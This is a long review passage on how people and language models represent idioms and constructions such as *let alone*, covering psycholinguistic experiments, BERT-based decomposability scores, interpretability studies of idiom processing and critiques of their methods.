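Decomposable idioms did better after every change, but the differences between classes were smaller than the drop in scores from changing a word at all. Replacing the verb lowered the scores of even the normally decomposable idioms by almost two points. Speakers evidently care about the conventional wording whether or not its parts make sense. With all three classes included, the size of the drop did not depend significantly on the class. It did only when Gibbs and colleagues left out the abnormally decomposable idioms, and then the result was significant across participants but marginal across idioms.

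A high rating might reflect the ordinary meaning of the new words rather than the survival of the idiom. *Burst the request* is closer in meaning to "propose marriage" than *punt the pail* is to "die", even for a reader who has never heard either idiom.

The students agreed well about the classes, with average agreement between 79% and 88%. But the researchers had chosen the idioms to supply enough examples of each class, and the instructions explained the classes. In *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026), Mi and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Debra Titone and Cynthia Connine in which fewer than half of the idioms produced consistent judgments. The students' instructions also gave *spill the beans* as an example of an abnormally decomposable idiom. Gibbs and Nayak had found that this class resists grammatical changes, yet *The beans were spilled* is good English.

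On the usage-based view, speakers learn from experience how flexible an idiom is. They put *lay down the law* in the passive because they have heard other people do it, and they don't vary *kick the bucket* because they almost always hear it in one form. Speakers could even get the sense that *law* means "rules" from hearing the word in different positions. If this view is right, familiarity, frequency and predictability should explain an idiom's behaviour better than decomposability does.

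The accounts are partly compatible. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that *A torch was carried by John for Jane* sounds odd because the passive draws attention to the torch, which is only a metaphor. A construction grammarian could accept this explanation because it attributes the restriction to the function of the passive construction. The boundary between the classes is also not strict. Part of Bargmann's doctoral dissertation covers variation in *kick the bucket* itself, including the pattern *X kicks Y's bucket*.

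### How people retrieve idioms

Early experiments seemed to favour the view that idioms are stored whole. In *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, Swinney and Cutler (1979) asked people to decide whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. People accepted idioms faster than matched ordinary phrases. If they had to work out the literal meaning before finding the idiomatic one, they should have been slower to accept idioms.

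Cacciari and Tabossi (1988), in *The comprehension of idioms*, measured which meaning of an idiom becomes active first. Participants heard a sentence and then decided whether a string of letters on a screen was a word, which people do faster when the word relates to something they have just understood. When participants could predict the idiom before it ended, they responded faster to words related to its idiomatic meaning. When they could not recognise the idiom until its last word, they responded faster to words related to that word's literal meaning, and both meanings were active 300 milliseconds later.

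Cacciari and Tabossi concluded that listeners interpret an idiom's words literally until they have heard enough to recognise a familiar configuration. This configuration hypothesis doesn't require a separate, idiomatic version of each word. Fanari (2010) reports further support for it in *The role of length and context in spoken idiom comprehension*. After a neutral context, the idiomatic meaning was active by the end of long idioms but not of short ones. When the context already suggested the idiomatic meaning, that meaning was active by the end of short idioms too.

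Speakers, unlike listeners, know what they mean before they start. In 1997, J. Cooper Cutting and Kathryn Bock showed people pairs of idioms and asked them to produce one quickly. People sometimes blended the two, as in *meet the bucket maker*. They blended idioms with similar grammar more often, so they could not have been reciting unanalysed strings. They made as many errors with decomposable idioms as with nondecomposable ones.

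Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen (2006), in *Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases*, looked for evidence in speech without errors. Sixteen Dutch students memorised phrases paired with prompts, such as the idiom *viel buiten de boot* (literally "fell outside the boat", meaning "was excluded") or the ordinary phrase *ging met de boot* ("took the boat"). When the prompt appeared, they heard either the noun from the phrase or an unrelated word, and had to say the phrase. Hearing the noun instead of an unrelated word made them start speaking 57 milliseconds sooner for ordinary phrases and 115 milliseconds sooner for idioms.

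The benefit for both kinds of phrase suggests that speakers use the ordinary word *boot* in each. Sprenger and colleagues attribute the larger benefit for idioms to a shared entry, which they call a superlemma, that spreads activation from the noun to the other words. The superlemma for *hit the road* connects the three ordinary words, specifies their grammatical roles and records restrictions, such as the lack of a passive. In two further experiments, they found that the literal meanings of the words become active as people produce idioms. Decomposability did not affect how much hearing the noun helped.

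A superlemma is very close to what construction grammarians call a construction with fixed parts. But the experiment doesn't establish that only idioms have superlemmas. The ordinary phrases were not especially familiar, so the extra benefit might come from the strong association between words that people often hear together. Arnon and Snider's result with *don't have to worry* is a reason to expect frequency effects in regular phrases too. Findlay and Carrol (2019), in *Semantic richness and idiom processing*, report broad agreement that idioms have at least some representation of their own in the mental lexicon. The remaining dispute is largely about how that representation relates to the idiom's individual words.

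### A decomposability score from BERT

Human ratings can reflect anything a person knows about an idiom, including its history and the situations it fits. Mi and colleagues therefore used language models to study what a learner could learn about idioms from text alone. They worked mainly with BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each position, and a newer version, ModernBERT.

Their measure starts from a sentence with an idiom and a paraphrase that replaces the idiom with its meaning. For example, the paraphrase of a sentence containing *rule of thumb* has *general principle* instead. The model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and the researchers measure how similar the two vectors are. They then hide one word of the idiom at a time behind a mask and measure the similarity again:

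Δⱼ = | similarity(sentence, paraphrase) − similarity(sentence without word j, paraphrase) |

Δⱼ is the contribution of word j. The version of the decomposability score used for most comparisons is the sum of these contributions. In *rule of thumb*, hiding *rule* changes the similarity by 0.077, *of* by 0.066 and *thumb* by 0.067, for a total of 0.210. In *food for thought*, the changes are 0.008, 0.011 and 0.014, for a total of 0.032.

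This example is troubling because Mi and colleagues introduce *rule of thumb* as the less decomposable of the two, yet it scores more than six times as high. The measure records whether the model needs a word to connect the sentence with its paraphrase, not whether the word carries part of the meaning. Without *bucket*, nothing in *He kicked the …* suggests death, so *bucket* could score high although it has no separate meaning in the idiom. Adding up the contributions also favours longer idioms. Among the idioms with human ratings, *put someone's heart and soul* scored highest and *in the saddle* was among the lowest.

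The researchers measured each idiom's flexibility by counting how often it appeared in five forms in the enTenTen web corpus. These are the counts for *break somebody's heart*.

| Form | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (*broke her heart*) | 84,758 | 0.749 |
| Passive (*her heart was broken*) | 13,526 | 0.120 |
| With an adverb (*really broke her heart*) | 13,092 | 0.116 |
| With an adjective (*broke her poor heart*) | 1,719 | 0.015 |
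| As a noun (*the breaking of her heart*) | 15 | 0.0001 |

They combined the shares into a single number, the entropy, which is high when an idiom spreads its uses evenly over many forms:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of each form. An idiom that always appears in its basic form scores 0, and one that appears equally often in all five forms scores 2.32. *Break somebody's heart* scores about 1.13. Mi and colleagues give 0.77 because their worked example uses natural logarithms and rounded shares.

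### What the score predicts

Across 90 idioms, the highest correlation between BERT's scores and human ratings was 0.24. The scores therefore account for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings, so the two mostly measure different things. The 95% confidence interval (0.07 to 0.40) excludes zero, but it is calculated as if the researchers had chosen the method in advance. They selected the strongest result after trying six models (122 layers in total), several similarity measures and several ways of combining the words' contributions. Some of these combinations would produce a positive correlation by chance.

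The decomposition hypothesis predicts that more decomposable idioms will be more flexible. The correlations with flexibility were small and often in the opposite direction, reaching −0.16 at most. Using the settings that best matched human ratings, Mi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 for prepositional idioms such as *off the hook* and −0.02 for verb phrases. Verb phrases matter most here because the hypothesis mainly concerns idioms like *pop the question*. Prepositional idioms have no verb to make passive, so their form limits their flexibility regardless of what their words mean.

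The lack of a relationship for verb phrases is not strong evidence against the hypothesis, because the score hardly agrees with human judgments and so may be a poor measure of decomposability. The human ratings are harder to dismiss, and they did not significantly predict flexibility either.

Even that result doesn't directly contradict Gibbs and Nayak. They asked which changes people would accept, whereas a corpus records only the changes people had reason to make. A speaker may accept a passive that she never needs to use. The corpus measure also counts an adverb before the verb as variation, as in *finally kicked the bucket*, though this leaves the idiom intact. Adverbs account for almost a third of the entropy of *break somebody's heart*. Mi and colleagues have good evidence that decomposability poorly predicts how people vary idioms in web text, but weaker evidence about which variations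 their grammar allows.

The results for frequency were closer to the usage-based view. People rated more frequent idioms as less decomposable (a regression coefficient of −0.20, p = 0.02), and one model, the version of BERT-large that distinguishes capital letters, showed a similar effect (−0.29, p < 0.001). Mi and colleagues conclude that speakers and models treat frequent idioms as wholes. They call the relationship between frequency and decomposability robust, but they found no significant effect in the other five models, including the BERT-large model whose scores had best matched human ratings.

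The direction of cause is also uncertain. Repetition may make people stop noticing an idiom's parts, as entrenchment would predict. Or an idiom with an obscure meaning may survive only if people use it often enough for others to learn it, just as the irregular form *kept* survives better than the less common *wept*. Both explanations fit a usage-based theory, but only the first is about how a speaker stores the idiom.

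### One hundred checkpoints

Mi and colleagues next studied how OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, which each have 7 billion weights, represented idioms over the course of training. They used 100 checkpoints from each model, which are copies the developers had saved at intervals. At every checkpoint, they measured how similar the model's representation of an idiomatic sentence was to its representation of the paraphrase. They took rising similarity as a sign that the model was learning the idiom's meaning.

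They then estimated how three properties affected the similarity and whether these effects changed during training. The properties are on a common scale, so the sizes of the effects below can be compared.

| Property of the idiom | Change in its effect as training progressed |
|---|---|
| Decomposability | −0.0010 |
| Frequency | −0.0008 |
| Surprisal | −0.0007 |

Idioms that were more frequent or more decomposable were closer to their paraphrases, and these effects shrank slightly during training. Idioms with higher surprisal were further from their paraphrases, and that effect grew slightly, although Mi and colleagues describe all three as weakening. They reasonably argue that frequency alone is not enough, since all three properties contribute, but they emphasise surprisal over frequency even though the change for frequency is slightly larger. The statistical evidence for an average effect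 over training was also stronger for frequency, with an absolute z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 229, against 203 for surprisal. Usage-based theories include both properties, so this part of the result doesn't favour one such theory over another.

Decomposability has the largest number, but the scores came from BERT, not OLMo. Mi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their measure needs a model that uses words on both sides of the mask, and OLMo uses only the words to the left. A BERT score can still describe a property of a sentence, as a human rating can, but it doesn't show how OLMo divides up the meaning. Both the score and the outcome also depend on comparing idiomatic sentences with their paraphrases, so some feature of those pairs could affect both.

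The effects are tiny compared with the similarity itself, which averaged roughly 0.95 to 0.98 in all layers but the first. A sentence and its paraphrase usually share most of their words, so even a model that had learned nothing about the idiom might represent them similarly. The very high z-scores don't offer much reassurance, because the analysis counted each sentence again at every layer and checkpoint, and the resulting thousands of measurements of the same idiom are not independent.

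### Heads that connect the words of an idiom

Researchers can study how a model connects an idiom's words by altering its internal calculations and seeing what changes. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, numbered from 0. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one, and an MLP, which transforms each token's representation separately.

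In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) examined eight English idioms in Gemma 2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. For *a piece of cake*, he compared the model's representations of three sentences: *That was a piece of cake*, *That was a slice of cake* and *That was easy*. He measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. By layer 4, the idiom had a similarity of about 0.6 to *That was easy*, while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. The model had therefore begun to represent the figurative meaning within a few layers.

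Gomes then used path patching, which replaces one connection at a time in the model's processing of the idiom with the corresponding connection from an altered version. He kept a connection as part of the idiom's circuit if replacing it made the idiom less similar to *That was easy* by more than a small threshold. Most of the exchange between words happened in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5.

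Some attention heads mattered for several idioms, and Gomes calls them idiom heads. The clearest example, head 0 in layer 2, contributed to six of the eight idioms. Interfering with its contribution to *kicked the bucket* lowered the similarity to *He died* by 0.20. However, the head seems to connect the specific words of each idiom rather than detect idioms in general. An attention head multiplies a query vector from the current token by a key vector from an earlier one, and a higher product produces stronger attention. The product was 72 for *bucket* and *kicked*, and between 70 and 81 for the matching words of three other idioms. For mismatched pairs such as *boat* and *hit*, it ranged from 0 to 50.

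Gomes also found that early processing of an idiom's words strengthens the attention between them in later layers, an effect he calls augmented reception. Changing *the* to *a* or *this* in *kicked the bucket* affected how strongly *bucket* later attended to *kicked*, so even a word with little meaning of its own can help to identify the idiom.

These results most resemble the hybrid accounts of people. Individual words contribute to a figurative representation of the whole phrase, and the same mechanisms process phrases with different contents, roughly as Sprenger and colleagues propose for superlemmas. Most of this processing happened at the last word, much as Cacciari and Tabossi's listeners could recognise some idioms only at the end. But the design made that result likely, because Gemma cannot use later words to interpret earlier ones, so only the last token has access to the whole idiom,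 and Gomes measured the meaning at that token.

The name "idiom heads" may also be too narrow. All eight test phrases were idioms, so the same heads may also connect the words of familiar literal phrases such as *bride and groom*. If so, they would be evidence that the model stores formulaic expressions in general, which would fit construction grammar at least as well. Gomes limits his conclusions to English idioms in one model and calls for tests with more languages and models.

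### Two routes for two meanings

Gomes mostly studied how the figurative meaning forms. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to the literal meaning meanwhile. The researchers tested 245 idioms that can also be read literally, mainly in Llama 3.2-1B, and repeated the main experiments in three other models. Each sentence ended with *because*, and they compared the probabilities of continuations that fitted one reading or the other. For instance, a continuation of *She broke the ice because* could mention an awkward silence or a frozen pond.

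Oh and colleagues first disabled parts of the network. With the early layers disabled at the idiom's tokens, the model gave less support to figurative continuations and more to literal ones. Those layers therefore seem to retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. They also identified the 20 attention heads with the strongest effect of this kind. Fourteen were in the first two layers, which broadly agrees with Gomes's finding that the words of an idiom interact early.

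The researchers then traced how the meanings travel from the idiom to the model's prediction. Information can pass through the representation of *because* in the middle layers, or it can reach the final prediction directly from the idiom's tokens. To separate these routes, the researchers replaced the model's internal activity on one route with activity from a literal or figurative paraphrase. The table gives the largest shifts in support for each kind of continuation.

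| Intervention | Figurative | Literal |
|---|---|---|
| Put a figurative paraphrase into the route through *because* | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Put a literal paraphrase into the route through *because* | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Remove the literal meaning from the direct route | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Remove the figurative meaning from the direct route | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Both routes carry both meanings, but Oh and colleagues conclude that the route through *because* favours the figurative meaning and the direct route favours the literal one. The evidence is clearer for the direct route, because removing the literal meaning there had at least twice the effect of removing the figurative one. The effects were more even on the route through *because*.

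Context affected the process from the start. Disabling early MLPs reduced support for the figurative reading by as much as 0.62 after a figurative context but only 0.33 after a literal one. The model still retrieved some figurative meaning after a literal context. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then helped correct this, since disabling it made literal readings less likely and figurative ones more likely. Making the idiom's tokens attend to the opposite context shifted the interpretation mainly in layers 2 to 6.

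A model that retrieves a figurative meaning early and keeps a literal one available resembles the hybrid accounts more than a theory in which people store only the whole phrase. The order looks different from the configuration hypothesis, in which listeners begin with literal word meanings. But in one sense the model also begins with separate words, because each word enters Llama with a representation that doesn't yet depend on its neighbours. Llama then processes every word through all its layers, which don't correspond to moments in a listener's experience, so a delay of 300 milliseconds in people has no obvious equivalent in a number of layers.

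Oh and colleagues warn that disabling or replacing internal activity can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. For the experiments with context, they kept only the items where context shifted the model's preferences in the right direction. Their account therefore describes how the model succeeds and may not explain the failures on literal sentences in DICE. A model could have both routes and still give too much weight to one of them.

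### Using both meanings in a joke

Wordplay tests whether somebody can use an idiom's literal and figurative meanings together. In *(Don't) Take This Literally*, Pagliai compared people and models on 16 Italian idioms in short dialogues. In one version of a dialogue, a speaker worries about taking a small child across busy streets in Tokyo, and the other replies that if you have to take her by hand, you should have a firm grip. In the other version, the first speaker is helping a child with learning disabilities learn basic maths. The reply is the same, but *prendere per mano* ("take by hand") now means to guide someone, and the firm grip makes sense only as a play on the literal words.

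People and models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the reply was. Pagliai tested GPT-5 mini with low and high reasoning effort and GPT-4.1 mini with two randomness settings, running each dialogue 42 times to match the 42 human participants. The correlations between human and model ratings were 0.62 to 0.73 for the literal dialogues and 0.44 to 0.62 for the wordplay. These estimates are rough because there were only 16 idioms; a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.85.

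The average ratings are more informative. Pagliai divided the idioms by an index that combines how decomposable they are, how transparent their meaning is and how plausible their literal reading is. People found literal continuations easier to accept after idioms with a high index, in both literal and wordplay dialogues. The models showed the same preference in literal dialogues, and GPT-4.1 mini's was stronger than people's. In wordplay dialogues, the models' preference was weaker than people's or absent.

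The human result fits a hybrid account, in which speakers can return to the words of an idiom after understanding the whole. It also suggests that decomposability may play a role that counting passives in a corpus would miss, though the index doesn't separate it from the other two properties. Oh and colleagues found that much smaller models have both meanings available, but the models' ratings here suggest that this may not be enough to relate the meanings as people do. Pagliai measured only ratings, so the models may have failed to detect the second meaning, or interpreted the joke correctly but rated its acceptability by different standards.

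## "Let alone" and other partly fixed expressions: learning the form and learning the meaning

*Kick the bucket* hardly changes from one use to the next, so a learner can memorise the phrase along with its meaning. *Let alone* has only two fixed words, so a model that has memorised them still has to work out what each new sentence implies.

Someone who hears *I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate* learns that the red crate is harder to lift, and so presumably heavier, though no word in the sentence mentions weight. The two crates are points on the kind of scale that Fillmore and colleagues described. The scale orders things by how hard they are to manage, so its direction depends on the rest of the sentence. In *They couldn't see a bright light, let alone a dim one*, the second light is harder to see because it is dimmer.

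Readers can often infer what *let alone* implies from world knowledge, such as the fact that dim lights are hard to see. But they can't know which of two crates is heavier that way, so in a sentence comparing their weights, the information has to come from *let alone* itself. Someone who uses the phrase in all the right places but can't tell from such a sentence which crate is heavier has learned its form without its meaning.

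### Recognising a pattern without using it

The first thorough study of this gap was about *the more, the merrier* and other sentences of the form *the X-er, the Y-er*. *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. A simple classifier, called a probe, trained on the models' internal representations could tell *The harder the two cats fight* from *The harder two fight the cats*, which has the same words but a different structure. The models did no better than chance when they had to use the meaning. Given that the stronger you are, the faster you are, and that one person is stronger than another, they could not reliably choose *faster* over *slower* to describe the first person.

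### How strongly a context fixes a word

A probe can find information in a model that plays no part in the model's predictions. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, therefore measured the predictions themselves. They hid one word of a sentence and recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to that word, a measure they call global affinity:

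affinity of a word = P(word | all the other words in the sentence)

When *let* was hidden in *He has not been put on trial, let alone found guilty*, RoBERTa gave it a probability of 99%. It gave *alone* the same probability when that word was hidden instead.

A 2024 study by Shijia Zhou and others concluded that models could not reliably tell apart three kinds of sentence with *so* and *that*. In *It was so big that it fell over*, the size caused the fall. In *I was so happy that I was freed*, the freedom caused the happiness, and in *I was so certain that I saw you*, neither part caused the other. Only the first kind needs *so*, since people can say *very happy that I was freed* but not *very big that it fell over*. But Rozner and colleagues found that a single cut-off in the affinity of *so* sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly, after dealing with six mislabelled or invalid examples. They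 picked the cut-off using the same sentences, but almost any value between 0.6 and 0.9 would have worked.

That result concerns which word RoBERTa predicts, and doesn't show that the model could answer a question about cause and effect. A follow-up came a little closer, using sentences such as *I was so excited that I saw you that I told my mom*. The researchers tested how much hiding each *that* changed the prediction for *so*. In all 31 sentences, the *that* introducing the result had the largest effect.

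Rozner and colleagues point out that high affinity can come from something other than a construction. In *Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer*, *hardware* has an affinity of 0.92, largely because *hammer* appears later in the sentence. Fixed expressions can also have low affinity. RoBERTa assigns a high probability to the band name *Green Day* only if the sentence has already mentioned a band or something similar.

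RoBERTa was trained on about 30 billion words, whereas a child probably hears fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) applied the measure to eight human-scale models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge, four limited to 100 million words and four to 10 million. The table gives results for five of them, with RoBERTa for comparison. The first three results columns show average affinities in percent. The last shows how much of its probability the model assigned to comparative words, such as *better*, in the open slot of *the X-er, the Y-er*.

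| Model | Words of training text | *let* / *alone* | *much* / *less* | *the* in *the X-er* | Comparative in the slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 94.7 / 94.2 | 62.3 / 52.2 | 91.6 | 99.7 |
| LTG-BERT | 100 million | 43.9 / 38.5 | 22.4 / 7.7 | 69.2 | 96.5 |
| BERTtime | 100 million | 1.5 / 3.5 | 10.4 / 5.0 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 45.3 / 53.2 | 5.9 / 2.6 | 85.8 | 96.4 |
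| LTG-BERT | 10 million | 0.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.8 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | about 30 billion | 98.5 / 99.6 | 93.5 / 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.9 |

The best human-scale model came close to RoBERTa on *let alone*. Others with the same word limit had hardly learned it, so the amount of text is only part of the explanation. Most of the models learned what can fill the open slot more easily than they learned the words *let alone*. The larger GPT-BERT also generalised to phrases like *day upon day*, giving the repeated noun an average probability of 81%, even for nouns that never occurred in this pattern in its training text. A learner can infer from related phrases that a slot takes comparatives or repeated nouns, but has to encounter *let alone* to learn those exact words.

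*Much less* has nearly the same meaning as *let alone* (*He can't walk, much less run*). It appeared more often in GPT-BERT's training text, 765 times to 439, but the model learned *let alone* better. Using RoBERTa to sort the examples, Rozner and colleagues estimated that almost all the uses of *let alone* belonged to the construction, but only about 100 of the uses of *much less* did. The rest were phrases like *worked much less than Mary*. Predicting from string counts which expression the model would learn better would therefore have given the wrong answer, and such counts can also mislead researchers about idioms that people use literally as well.

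The models did worst on idioms. Rozner and colleagues tested whether words had higher affinity in figurative uses than in literal ones, using a score on which 50 is chance. RoBERTa-large scored 69 and the larger GPT-BERT 55. The other seven human-scale models scored between 34 and 42, meaning the words were less predictable for them in figurative uses, probably because most of the idioms appeared too rarely in their training data for the models to learn to predict them.

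### A human-scale model that learned the form only

*Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same human-scale models learn both the form and the meaning of *let alone*. The researchers trained two copies of a model with 97 million weights on the BabyLM corpus of 100 million words and averaged their results. *Let alone* occurs fewer than 300 times in that corpus.

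The tests of form used three ways in which *let alone* differs from *and*. *Let alone* usually needs a negative, so *I could lift the orange crate let alone the green crate* is wrong. It can't join two full clauses, and it can't appear in a cleft sentence like *It is the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses that I couldn't afford*. A model passed an item if the forbidden change lowered the model's score for the *let alone* sentence more than for the same sentence with *and*. This had to hold with the colours in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The models passed 98.6% of the items on negatives, 88.1% on clauses and 96.5% on cleft sentences.

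To test meaning, the researchers followed *I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses* with a sentence saying which pair was more expensive. Compared with *and* in the same context, *let alone* should increase the model's preference for the sentence saying the black pair was more expensive. The models passed 4.9% of these items.

The models could have scored so far below 25% without having learned the meaning backwards. Replacing *and* with *let alone* barely changed their preferences, and if that small change depended on the colour words, a model would be right in one order and wrong in the other. The items were solvable, since GPT-4.1 got 94% right when the researchers asked it which sentence was more likely to be true.

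The researchers then removed sentences from the corpus and trained new models, as Misra and Mahowald had done with *a beautiful five days*. The relatives of *let alone* in the table are *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*.

| Removed from the training text | Needs a negative | Can't join clauses | Can't follow *It is* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
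| *Let alone* and its relatives | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 9.3 |
| Those, and *more than* and *less than* | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 11.2 |
| Every sentence with *let* | 71.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Every sentence with *alone* | 85.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Every sentence with either word | 62.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

Models trained without *let alone* still followed its restrictions, so they must have learned them from other sentences. But they more often penalised a form that English allows, as in *I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate*. Because this form is acceptable, a model that has learned the pattern should score near the 25% expected by chance when the researchers test whether it penalises the form. The score rose from 37.5% to 58.1% when they removed *let alone* and related expressions from the training data.

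Scivetti and colleagues suggest that the models partly build *let alone* from what they have learned about *let* and *alone* elsewhere. That would surprise construction grammarians, because neither word behaves in *let alone* as it does in *let me go* or *she lives alone*. But the evidence is weak, because a model that has never seen *let* has no useful representation of it, and unfamiliar words can disturb its predictions in other ways. The scores of 0%, far below chance, point to such a disturbance rather than a simple loss of knowledge.

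The test of negatives has its own problem, because models that had seen neither word still passed 62.9% of its items. The researchers suspect the cause is *and*, which speakers often replace with *or* after a negative. Removing the negative could therefore improve the *and* sentence, and a model could pass the item for that reason, regardless of what it had learned about *let alone*.

### Sentences with a natural scale

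The two pairs of sunglasses also have no natural order. A model might understand *let alone* when the scale is obvious and fail only when it has to imagine one. To test this, *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (May 2026) used things that differ in size, brightness, beauty or quality, such as a tiny rock and a huge one. The researchers created roughly 3,500 sentence pairs for each of *let alone*, *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*, and tested 36 models.

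A natural scale creates a new difficulty, since a model could choose the right follow-up just by knowing about rocks. The researchers therefore compared each sentence with a control that has *or* in place of *let alone*. Each context has a true follow-up, *Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one*, and a false one with *harder*. The first step is to calculate how much more surprising the false one is:

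D(context) = surprisal(false follow-up | context) − surprisal(true follow-up | context)

The model gets the item right if

D(*let alone*) > D(*or*)

Suppose a model gives these surprisals, in bits. The numbers are invented.

| Context | True follow-up | False follow-up | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one* | 20.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one* | 21.0 | 23.5 | 2.5 |

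After *or*, the model already gives the true follow-up about 5.7 times the probability of the false one (2 to the power of 2.5), because it has learned that huge rocks are heavy. After *let alone*, the ratio is 16 (2 to the power of 4). The extra 1.5 bits come from the construction, so the item counts as right. If D had been 2.0 after *let alone*, the item would count as wrong, although the model would still prefer the true follow-up. The score doesn't depend on the size of the increase, so a high score means that *let alone* reliably strengthens a model's preference for the true follow-up, perhaps only slightly.

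The table gives averages over the four constructions for some of the models. A model guessing at random would get about half the items right. The form scores come from tests much like those in *Unpacking Let Alone*.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Form (%) | Meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 180 billion | 98.4 | 50.9 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 3 billion | 69.4 | 49.5 |
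| Ettin encoder | 150 million | 2 trillion | 94.8 | 78.0 |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 260 billion | 99.4 | 52.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 96.7 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 13 billion | 5 trillion | not tested | 63.9 |

Almost all models with fewer than roughly 400 million weights scored at or below chance on meaning. The clearest exception was the smaller Ettin encoder. Some models above that size did very well, but others did not. OLMo-2 13B did far worse than Pythia-12b, even though it has slightly more weights and was trained on about twenty times as much text. In a statistical model that included the number of weights, the amount of training text and the type of model, only the number of weights had a significant effect.

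Success with the meaning of such rare constructions had seemed limited to the largest commercial models, but with the better sentences, open models hundreds of times smaller than those with 100 billion weights or more also succeeded. The new items are also less demanding, because the word *huge* supplies the order that a hearer of the sentence about the crates has to learn from *let alone*. To test whether models depended on that help, the researchers reversed some items, as in *I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one*, where *let alone* absurdly implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift than huge ones. Pythia-12b still shifted towards the absurd follow-up. Two Ettin models relied more on what is plausible, especially early in training.

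None of this shows that models trained on a human-scale amount of text can learn the meaning. The paper reports that such models failed every test of meaning, but none of the 36 models it lists is human-scale. The smallest training text listed is BERT's, at 3 billion tokens. The test with the sunglasses is still the direct evidence that human-scale models fail.

Results from OPT-125M make that failure harder to interpret. It has the same design as the human-scale model in *Unpacking Let Alone* and only slightly more weights. It was trained on about 1,800 times as much text, yet still scored at chance on the easier sentences. The human-scale model may therefore have failed because it was too small, not only because it had too little training text. Training a model with several billion weights on 100 million words would help separate the two explanations, although the model might simply memorise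 so small a corpus.

### Form first, meaning later

Many construction grammarians expect people to learn a construction's form and meaning together. The 2026 study examined when a model learns each, using 19 saved copies of Pythia-12b from different points in training. The model reached its best scores on form early. Its score on BLiMP, a general grammar test, also levelled off before its scores on the meaning of *let alone* and related expressions rose above chance.

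The meaning scores kept rising through training, much like scores on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge. When the model improved from one saved copy to another on EWoK's questions about physical relations, it also tended to improve on the meaning of the four constructions (a correlation of 0.48). Improvements in form and in meaning were almost uncorrelated. The model improved more steadily on *let alone*, the most frequent and least ambiguous of the four, than on the others. In a sample of 100 uses of each string from a corpus of American English, all 100 uses of *let alone* belonged to the construction, but only 31 of *never mind* did.

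The order might partly reflect the tests. A model can reject *let alone* between two clauses by learning which words usually follow it, but to pass a meaning item, it must connect two sentences and compare two objects. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of test draw on different parts of the language. With an equally simple test of meaning, the gap might be smaller. The correlation with EWoK also fits a model that learned the link between *let alone* and a scale fairly early but could not use it until it had learned enough about rocks and lights.

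### The same form with a different meaning

A model that connects a form with its meaning should also detect when the usual meaning doesn't apply. *He hammered the metal flat* means that the hammering made the metal flat. *I bought the apples fresh* has the same sequence of subject, verb, object and adjective, but buying the apples didn't make them fresh. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both kinds of sentence by asking whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

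The first test had 435 items from eight constructions, including *let alone* and *the X-er, the Y-er*. The researchers chose sentences with less common words, such as *I brushed my hair smooth*, since *made my hair smooth* would be far more common in a model's training data. The second test had 99 items from five patterns that look like constructions in the first test but mean something else. No such pattern exists for *let alone*, so it appeared only in the first test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models were given no worked examples.

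| | Usual meaning | Same form, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| o1 | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 52 |

The drop of over 40 points that the paper emphasises occurred only in o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons before answering. GPT-4o's score fell by 30 points and Llama 3's by 22. Three worked examples raised GPT-4o's score to 96% on the first test but made no real difference on the second.

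GPT-4o did well on *let alone*, getting 88% of the items right, but this was one of its two weakest constructions. GPT-3.5 got 67% right. In one sentence, not everybody accepted a man named Beecher *as a preacher, let alone as a Man of God*. GPT-4o wrongly answered that his reputation as a Man of God was easier to accept.

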